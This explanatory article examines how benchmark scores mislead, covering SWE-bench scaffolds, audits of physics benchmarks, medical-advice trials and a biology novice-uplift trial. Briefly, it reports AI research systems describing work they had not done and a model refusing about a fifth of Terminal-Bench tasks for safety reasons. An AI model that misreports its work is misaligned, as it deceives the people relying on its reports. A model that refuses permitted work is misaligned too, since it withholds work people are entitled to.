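Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches can offset each other in a benchmark score. Suppose a model correctly fixes 60 of 100 bugs. If the tests reject 10 of those fixes and accept 12 bad patches, the score is 62%, which is close to the true 60% even though the tests gave the wrong result for 22 patches. A company choosing which patches to install would care more about those 22 errors than about the total.

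### How the set-up changes the score

SWE-bench scores also depend on the scaffold around the model. One scaffold might let the model run the code and read the error messages, while another makes it write a patch without trying it. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing the scaffold moves GPT-5's score on Verified by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Other comparisons from OpenAI, Brand and Denain and Vals AI show both larger and smaller effects:

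| Model | Benchmark | Lower score (scaffold) | Higher score (scaffold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks | 2.7% (early search-based scaffold) | 28.3% (CodeR) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Verified | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) |
| GPT-5.5 | Verified | 76.2% (Factory) | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 85.8% (Claude Code) | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) |

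A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger differences. They are also large enough to change a ranking. The simple mini-SWE-agent, which lets a model only type commands, beat two commercial products, Factory and Claude Code, in the last two rows. The leaderboard's higher score would therefore mislead a buyer who plans to use Claude Code.

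Epoch AI recommends using a common scaffold to compare models, and the best available product to find out how much a model can do. Scores in its own tests rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Testers also do not always use the same tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for some of its models because of technical problems, and Epoch AI uses 484.

The company that runs the model can matter even more. Several firms offer the same freely available model, and Epoch AI compared their results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others. Some providers cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests that came too quickly.

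In this experiment Epoch AI counted such errors as wrong answers, which it does not normally do, so the low scores partly measure poor service. That makes them a worse measure of how much the model knows, but the errors still matter because a customer cannot use an empty answer. Epoch AI did not run this experiment on SWE-bench, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

### What the gains showed, and what came next

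The rise from 2% to 97% reflects real progress. Claude 2 could also have seen these projects in its training data, yet it solved almost none of the tasks. METR's maintainers also accepted more patches from newer models, although weak evidence suggests that this rate grew more slowly than the test scores. Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, responded on Hacker News to OpenAI's criticism, saying that models scoring below 93.9% still had room for improvement. This is a good argument for paying attention to a score of 40%, but a weaker one for paying attention to a difference of a few points near the top.

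Verified always measured a narrow ability. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized bugs in Python projects on their own. Developers had estimated that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half of the tasks came from Django, and half of the issues dated from 2020 or earlier. The benchmark left out most of the work of designing a new program, finding out what a vague request means, and maintaining a company's private code. A high score therefore does not show how much more software a team will produce with the model.

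Several other tests are now candidates to replace SWE-bench. The SWE-bench team has developed versions for other programming languages and for issues with images, along with two new benchmarks, CodeClash and AlgoTune. Snorkel AI promotes its own Senior SWE-bench as a test for models too capable for the older ones.

AI companies also report scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. This benchmark has some of the same problems. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's lead over Anthropic's models shrank or disappeared when they all used the same scaffold. Anthropic's score of 84.3% for Claude Fable 5 also includes work by the older Claude Opus 4.8, which took over the 20.9% of attempts that Fable 5 refused for safety reasons.

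OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing AI, instead of adapting old pull requests. It also favours keeping the tasks private and having trained people grade the answers, which costs far more than running automatic tests. A software company can do something similar on a small scale. Jimenez and colleagues designed their method to work with any Python repository on GitHub, so a company could adapt it to bugs its own staff have fixed in private code. It could generate patches with the model, scaffold and provider it plans to use, then have its maintainers review the ones that pass the tests.

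## Physics tests whose errors hid what the models could do

SWE-bench's faults could raise or lower a model's score, but the known errors in physics tests mostly lowered scores. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 70 research-level problems in theoretical physics. The best score was still only 30.6% in May 2026, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026). Physicists who used AI models in their own work reported much better results. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, tried to explain the difference by having physicists recheck the tests.

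### Twelve errors in 250 answers

The team, mostly at Yale University, examined six benchmarks. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics contain exercises like those in textbooks, exams and student competitions. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on the physics of solids and liquids) and HLE-Physics, the physics part of a broad test called Humanity's Last Exam. The audit covered only questions with a definite final answer and no pictures.

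On four of the benchmarks, all except CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the team gave 502 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The benchmarks' own grading rejected its answers to 250 of them. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model had up to five attempts before a question counted as rejected, and on the other two it had one. Physics PhD students then sorted the 250 cases by cause:

- In 143 cases, the question or the official answer was faulty.
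- In 95 cases, the model's answer was right and the grader marked it wrong.
- In 12 cases, the model had made a mistake.

One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6), and the official answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first fraction by √6 gives the second, so the two answers are equal. PHYBench's grading program compares how two formulas are written, and it gave the model no credit.

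An HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The official answer was −√2, but the ratio cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The question writer made an arithmetic error in the last step, and the correct value is 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector but gives neither its speed nor the distance.

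Two reviewers checked 196 of the 250 cases and chose the same cause in 71% of them. Most disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader. In 22 cases, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not, so a third reviewer decided. Even if all 22 had been counted as the model's mistakes, the total would have been at most 34, or 14% of the 250 cases. The students had seen a preliminary review written by an AI, though, which may have influenced them.

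The 12 mistakes do not give the model's error rate, because reviewers rechecked only the answers that had been marked wrong. They could find errors in the official answers that had lowered the model's score, but not errors that had raised it. If an official answer was wrong and the model gave the same answer, because it had memorised it or made the same slip, the question stayed among the 252 that nobody rechecked.

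### CritPt: from 32% to 94.4%

CritPt's official answers are secret, and its grading service reports only a total score, so the Yale team could not see which answers the service had marked wrong. Instead, specialists solved 56 of the 70 problems and graded the models against their own solutions. They found faults in 21 problems, repaired 19 and dropped the other two.

One problem is to find the lowest energy of a grid of interacting spins, but it omits the formula for the energy. Physicists describe spins in two common ways, which give answers that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer added the formula, which leaves one right answer without making the calculation easier.

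The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports a rise from about 32% to 94.4% for one model, with a warning that the two scores are not comparable. Ansari and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.6-Sol allow the change to be split into steps:

| Problems | Graded against | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 | Official answers | Average of 5 attempts | 32.3% |
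| 56, original wording | Yale solutions | Average of 4 attempts | 82.6% |
| 54, after repairs | Yale solutions | Average of 4 attempts | 87.5% |
| 54, after repairs | Yale solutions | pass@4 | 94.4% |

The last step involves no improvement, because pass@4 requires only one success in four attempts. A physicist who asks each question once should expect 87.5% accuracy, or about one wrong answer in eight.

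By far the largest rise in GPT-5.6-Sol's score came before anyone had changed a question. Leaving out 14 problems cannot explain it. The model averaged 82.6% on the other 56, or about 46 problems solved, so it would have scored about 66% on all 70 even if it had failed the 14 omitted ones. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from differences in evaluation. GPT-5.6-Sol had software tools in the Yale runs, which may have helped, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had none and still rose from 17.7% to 54.6% on the repaired set.

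The 82.6% therefore depends on the Yale solutions being right. One reviewer handled each problem and could use AI tools, but was required to verify the results personally. If a tool led a reviewer into the same mistake as the model, the model would have received credit for a wrong answer. A separate audit by Anthropic provides some support for the score. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4%. However, Anthropic has an interest in a high score, and it used a different question set and grader.

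### Whether removing questions raised the scores

On the four benchmarks with rejected answers, the team removed faulty questions instead of repairing them. This can raise a score by itself. If a model solves s of n questions and reviewers remove r questions that it failed, its score rises from s/n to

s/(n − r)

although it has not solved anything new. The table compares this effect with GPT-5.6-Sol's corrected scores. The fourth column assumes that the model had failed every question the team removed, so it gives the most that removal could achieve.

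| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Highest score from removal alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 30.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 17.6% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 82.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 62.2% | 87.2% |

Removing faulty questions explains very little of the rise in scores on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where the main fault was that graders marked correct answers wrong. On CMT-Benchmark, the experts repaired 29 questions and removed only one. But on HLE-Physics, removing questions could account for the whole rise. GPT-5.6-Sol solved about 96 questions per attempt before the audit and about 91 afterwards, and its score rose because the test was much shorter.

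Removing the 86 questions is fair if all of them were faulty, since a model shouldn't lose marks for failing to match a wrong answer. But the higher score then depends on the reviewers' judgment of those questions. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after cover different sets of questions, but they say the model often gave a correct solution where the official one was wrong, so the removed questions were not simply ones it could not do.

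The review also favours GPT-5.6-Sol over its competitors, because the team checked only questions that this model had failed. If GPT-5.6-Sol matched the official answer to a faulty question and Gemini gave a better one, the question would have stayed in the test and counted against Gemini.

### Why hard benchmarks collect bad questions

Faults of this kind are also common well beyond physics. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and that take researchers hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human checks, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

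The chemistry and biology part of Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem. The research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

Difficult questions are harder to check, and selecting for difficulty can also concentrate the errors. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers. Existing models solve 90% of the sound questions and never match a wrong official answer. If the organisers keep only the questions that the models fail, they keep 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to 34%. Reviewing only rejected answers concentrates errors in the same way,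 which is one reason the Yale team found so many faults.

### Finding faulty questions with statistics

Few organisations can pay specialists to re-solve every question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to select the questions most worth checking, using the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. The method comes from the theory of exams for people.

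It starts from an assumption that anyone who ranks models by total score already makes, namely that the test measures one underlying ability. From this, the Stanford team derives a standard formula called the Rasch model. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty z, the probability of a right answer is

1/(1 + e^−(θ − z))

This rises with θ for every question, so better models should do better on each one. Models' results on any one question should also correlate positively with their total scores.

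Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 overall. On an ordinary question, the best three succeed and the other two fail, which gives a correlation of +0.87 between overall score and success on that question. On another question, only the two weakest models are marked correct, and the correlation is −0.87. One likely reason is that the official answer contains a common mistake, which the weaker models make and the stronger ones avoid. The method flags this question for an expert to review. It also checks whether results on each question agree with results on the others.

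Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method flagged had clear flaws. That percentage applies only to the flagged questions. Truong and colleagues say about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, are invalid, but in the data they used to test their method, human annotators marked 88 of 997 as invalid, or 8.8%. Some flaws are only in the grading. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark that expected "$5" and rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00".

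On the hardest tests, the method can miss wrong official answers. If every model fails a question, there is no variation between models and no correlation to calculate, so a question with a wrong official answer looks the same as one that is too difficult for all of them. The method can also flag a sound question that needs a different skill from the rest of the test. Experts therefore still have to check the questions, though the statistics can help them decide where to look.

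### Rankings that survive

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks but defends their use for ranking models. He argues that these rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, and that they tend to hold on new data even when the scores change.

The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated image-recognition research in the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set by repeating the original procedure. They took images from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and selected 10,000 photographs.

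Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, which amounted to losing about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A model that scores 80% on the old test would score about 69% on the new one, and a model that scores 75% would score about 63%. The better model's lead would grow slightly, from 5 points to about 6.

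The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues also recovered the old accuracy almost exactly by using only the easiest of their new photographs, and concluded that the new images were a little harder. Hardt describes a more extreme test called ImageNot, which researchers filled with noisy web images chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

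### Rankings in the physics audit

The physics scores before and after the audit offer a small test of Hardt's claim. On CritPt, six models kept the same order, although GPT-5.6-Sol's score nearly tripled and the weakest model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose from 5.4% to 28.2%. The order on HLE-Physics also stayed the same. On CMT-Benchmark, Kimi K3 fell from first to third, but the top three were within about three points of each other, or one or two questions. Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath also raised scores and left rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

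PHYBench is the clearest exception. GPT-5.6-Sol was originally last of three models, 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the better grading after the audit, it was first by 0.3 points. A grader that wrongly rejects one way of writing formulas can lower one model's score more than another's, so its errors do not cancel out in a comparison. Truong and colleagues give a similar case from GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second after reviewers revised the questions. Strong models have similar scores on an easy test, so a few bad questions can change their order.

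Even where the ranking of models stayed the same, it did not indicate how accurate they were. On CritPt, the order was unchanged, but the best score rose from 32.3% before the audit to 87.5% after it.

### Where Hardt thinks the method breaks down

Hardt thinks language models have weakened even the case for trusting benchmark rankings. ImageNet models normally learned from the same training set, whereas each language model learns from a different collection of web pages, which may include material similar to the test. A worse model can then rank higher because its training data prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes giving all the models the same extra training on the task before testing them.

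Rankings that combine many tasks are also unstable. Suppose the organisers rank models by their average position across three tasks, and model A beats model B on the first two but loses on the third. A averages 1.33 and B 1.67, so A leads. Then two weaker models enter, finishing below both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third. A drops to fourth on the third task and now averages 2. B still averages 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

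Hardt's most serious concern is that models may become better than the people who grade them. Using another model as the judge does not solve this. He reports that when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for the judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-graded answers would.

Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore, helped organise TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished physics problems that would each take a leading expert most of a day. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve almost 90% of them, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). When the researchers showed it the official answers to find out where it had gone wrong, it pointed out small errors in the physicists' work. After they rechecked the answers, its score was 49 out of 50.

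The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have copied the answers from the web. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) adds that turning off internet access had little effect on the models' accuracy. However, the problems called for known methods, which a model could have learned from the literature. Raju does not plan a harder set because he thinks the contributors have already supplied the hardest well-defined calculations they could.

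### Problems without a clear question

The Yale audit does not test the part of research that comes before anyone has stated a precise question. John Sous, one of its leaders, told The News International that AI models will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. He described building a model to explain something confusing as "very artistic", and said it was not yet clear whether AI could carry out research from start to finish. His team also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

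Repairing the problems removed some of this difficulty. The reviewer who added the missing formula to the CritPt spin problem did a job that would normally fall to the person asking the question. A researcher who leaves out the same detail needs an assistant that notices the omission. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes a test with 99 deliberately flawed mathematics problems, where a model earned credit only for identifying the flaw. No model identified the flaw in even half of them, and larger models and longer reasoning did not improve results as steadily as they did on solvable problems. The models were older than those in the Yale audit, so newer ones may do better.

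Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a test closer to real research, according to Inc. Russia. They gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics and materials science, with powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 papers the systems produced met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, most often because the system described work it had not done. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best results, also judged the papers. The scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so the exact counts are uncertain.

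## Medical advice: exam scores and what people did with the answers

The physics tests compared a model's answer with a correct one, but someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache has no correct answer to check against and must decide whether to call an ambulance. The outcome depends on what the person types, what the model replies and how the person interprets the reply. When researchers at the University of Oxford tested all three together, people did much worse than expected from the models' scores.

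### Scores on licensing questions

MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, which human candidates need about 60% to pass. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six models on 68 of the questions in spring 2025, and all scored between 81% and 96%. Those models are now old, and scores on MedQA have little room left to improve. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a similar situation for specialist exams. Models do well on the multiple-choice questions but less well on complex medical reasoning.

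### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults in four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

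Each participant worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The scenarios described the symptoms in everyday words and included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history. Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for every scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The team collected 600 answers from each group.

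The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
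| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people with models named a relevant condition, that ratio implies that about 47% of the control group did.

The models made no significant difference to how often people chose the right level of care. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Going to the right place for care probably matters more to a patient than knowing the name of the illness.

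Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists five has more chances of a match. The question about the level of care allowed only one choice, and the gap there was much smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant.

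The participants were also not ill. They received £2.25 each to imagine symptoms they had read about. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to read the reply carefully.

### Where the information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several people mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to reply.

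The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. In one conversation, the model recommended that a participant in Britain call both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two participants who got opposite advice after describing the same life-threatening bleed. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a dark room. This may be brittleness, but a single pair of conversations cannot show whether the wording or the random choice of tokens changed the advice.

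Information was also lost after the model replied. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 35% of final answers, so at least half of the participants who had seen a relevant condition left it out. The models' suggestions gave them little help in choosing, since they averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

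These participants had the same difficulty as the owners of the agents in the Princeton study, who could tell little from an agent's stated confidence about which tasks had failed. Two participants explained their decisions as if the model were a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". But some users noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them, and one withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

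### Whether cheaper tests would have predicted this

A trial with more than a thousand people is slow and expensive, so the team checked whether two cheaper tests would have given the same result. The first was a set of 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the trial's scenarios. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it had a success rate below 20%. Across models and scenarios, exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did. Some scores came from very few questions, only six for tinnitus, and the resulting noise could hide a weak relationship but could not explain gaps of 60 points.

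In the second test, GPT-4o played the patient, following a scenario and instructions to use everyday language, and consulted each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Scenarios that were easier for the simulated patients were only slightly easier for people choosing care, and no easier for people naming conditions. A developer who relied on simulated patients would therefore have overestimated people's average performance and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

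### Exam questions without the familiar answer

The exam scores may also overstate the models' medical knowledge. Bedi and colleagues took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model that had worked out the answer should choose the new option, while one that relied on recognizing a familiar option would choose another.

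All six models lost accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. These drops are much larger than those from changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and 68 questions are enough to detect them.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on patterns rather than reasoning. But the altered questions are also harder for a reason unrelated to memory. A candidate can answer an ordinary question by finding the best option, but to choose "None of the other answers", they must be sure that every other option is wrong. This is difficult in medicine, where the second-best treatment is often acceptable, and may be why 32 of the 100 questions were left out of the test. No doctors sat the altered exam, so nobody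 knows how many marks a person would lose.

The two reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Almost all leading models now reason at length before answering, so they might lose even less. However, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The closest later test is *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025), which added misleading context to MedQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 62.5% of its accuracy on questions about ethics, communication and patient safety, the subject where models were most fragile. Patients do sometimes give false information, although it is a harsher test than a missing option.

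### Novices in a laboratory

Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills. A second trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of practical tasks, with supervision only for safety. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to have the internet without any language models.

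Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, this is weak evidence about which group did better. One more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

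Before the trial, the team expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, while specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. The tasks were much harder than any of them expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures slightly favoured the models. People with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant, and they generally got further before they stopped. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with a useful amount of help or with none.

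The records of what people did resemble the Oxford transcripts. Models often gave wrong details for one of the tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did not do better on the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

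Trusting the benchmark would have led people to overestimate the danger here, whereas in medicine it would have led them to overestimate the benefit. Still, the trial is only weak reassurance, because its models are more than a year old and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case. A more skilled user, or one with better software, might get more out of the same models.

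### What a medical exam measures

Construct validity comes in several kinds. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues distinguish, among others:

- Face validity, which is whether the test looks like a reasonable measure.
- Content validity, which is whether it covers all the important parts of the ability.
- Predictive validity, which is whether its scores forecast later performance.

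As a measure of medical advice, MedQA has the first kind, since doctors have to pass the same sort of exam. It lacks the second because each question gives the relevant symptoms in medical language, so the candidate never has to get them out of a worried patient or make sure that the patient understood the answer. The Oxford trial is direct evidence that it lacks the third. MedQA may still be quite a good measure of medical knowledge.

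The same exam works better for people because a human candidate has usually spent years in medical school and on hospital wards. Examiners can leave out skills that candidates learn there. A language model has not had that training, so its score on the written questions doesn't show whether it has those skills.

The review suggests that few benchmark designers check for this. Andrew Bean, who also led the trial, and his team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for benchmarks of language models. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini discarded the clearly unsuitable ones, leaving 522. The expert reviewers read these, kept 445 and answered the same list of questions about each. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate.

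About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 38% took questions from human exams or other existing sources, and 81% scored at least some answers by whether they exactly matched a stored one. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, the comparison that exposed the problem in the Oxford trial.

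### Newer models

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. By then OpenAI had released several generations of better models, so the results could be considered out of date. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a family doctor who co-authored the trial responds to this objection by citing studies of newer models that suggest the same problems remain.

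Newer models make fewer mistakes when researchers test them alone. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) collected 211 doctor-confirmed errors from medical conversations and gave the same situations to 12 models. GPT-5.2 handled some kinds of case that GPT-5.1 had got wrong. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six leading models chose an acceptable level of urgency for 81.8% of 60 written cases. The Oxford models averaged 56.3% alone, but their cases and scoring were different. Changing only the required form of the answer moved four of the six models' scores by 4 to 13 points.

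Real patients are harder for AI systems than exam questions. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients from a Greek emergency department. The best models assigned the same urgency as the doctors in 61.7% of cases. The study treated the doctors' decisions as correct, so some of the disagreements may be the doctors' mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 was the best and most consistent, but all three models sometimes underestimated the urgency and made major safety errors.

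None of these studies tested a newer model with untrained people who then had to decide what to do. A better model would probably understand some of the participants whom the models in the Oxford study misunderstood. It is less clear that it would help people who ignore a correct suggestion. Bean and colleagues say they do not know whether higher benchmark scores will bring better results with real users or only widen the gap between the two.

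### Better interfaces

If much of the information is lost in conversation, changing the conversation might help more than changing the model. Doctors ask about relevant symptoms rather than waiting for patients to mention them. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a structured system for judging urgency, built around a language model. It chose the right course of action in 95% of test scenarios, compared with 47% for a plain model, which usually erred by overstating urgency. On a subset of 50 scenarios, the system reached 98%, while five expert nurses averaged 94.4%. However, these were again written scenarios, and the Oxford models had also done well on those.

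People can also learn to use a chatbot better. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave 2,113 people in China access to the same medical chatbot. Half first watched video lessons of up to 30 seconds each on topics such as how to start the conversation. This group's conversations showed a better awareness of their own health needs, scoring 2.95 on average compared with 2.34 for the others. Since both groups used the chatbot, the trial does not show whether either was better off than people without one.

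Another trial did have a group without AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote the specialist a report. Among 2,069 patients, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for those who used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Doctors rated the coordination of care at 3.69 with the chatbot, compared with 1.73 without it, and patients found it easier to communicate. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help when it asks the questions and leaves the decision to a doctor. The main outcomes were time and ratings, which do not show whether the patients' health improved.

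### Results in clinics

The largest test to measure patients' health enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, treated the patients. Half of the officers had a language model that read their notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes.

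With the model, 2.2% of patients had a treatment failure within 14 days, compared with 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77). The raw and adjusted results can differ in direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the model group and 24 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. The confidence interval for the adjusted ratio is 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial shows neither a benefit nor a harm, though a small benefit is possible and a large one unlikely.

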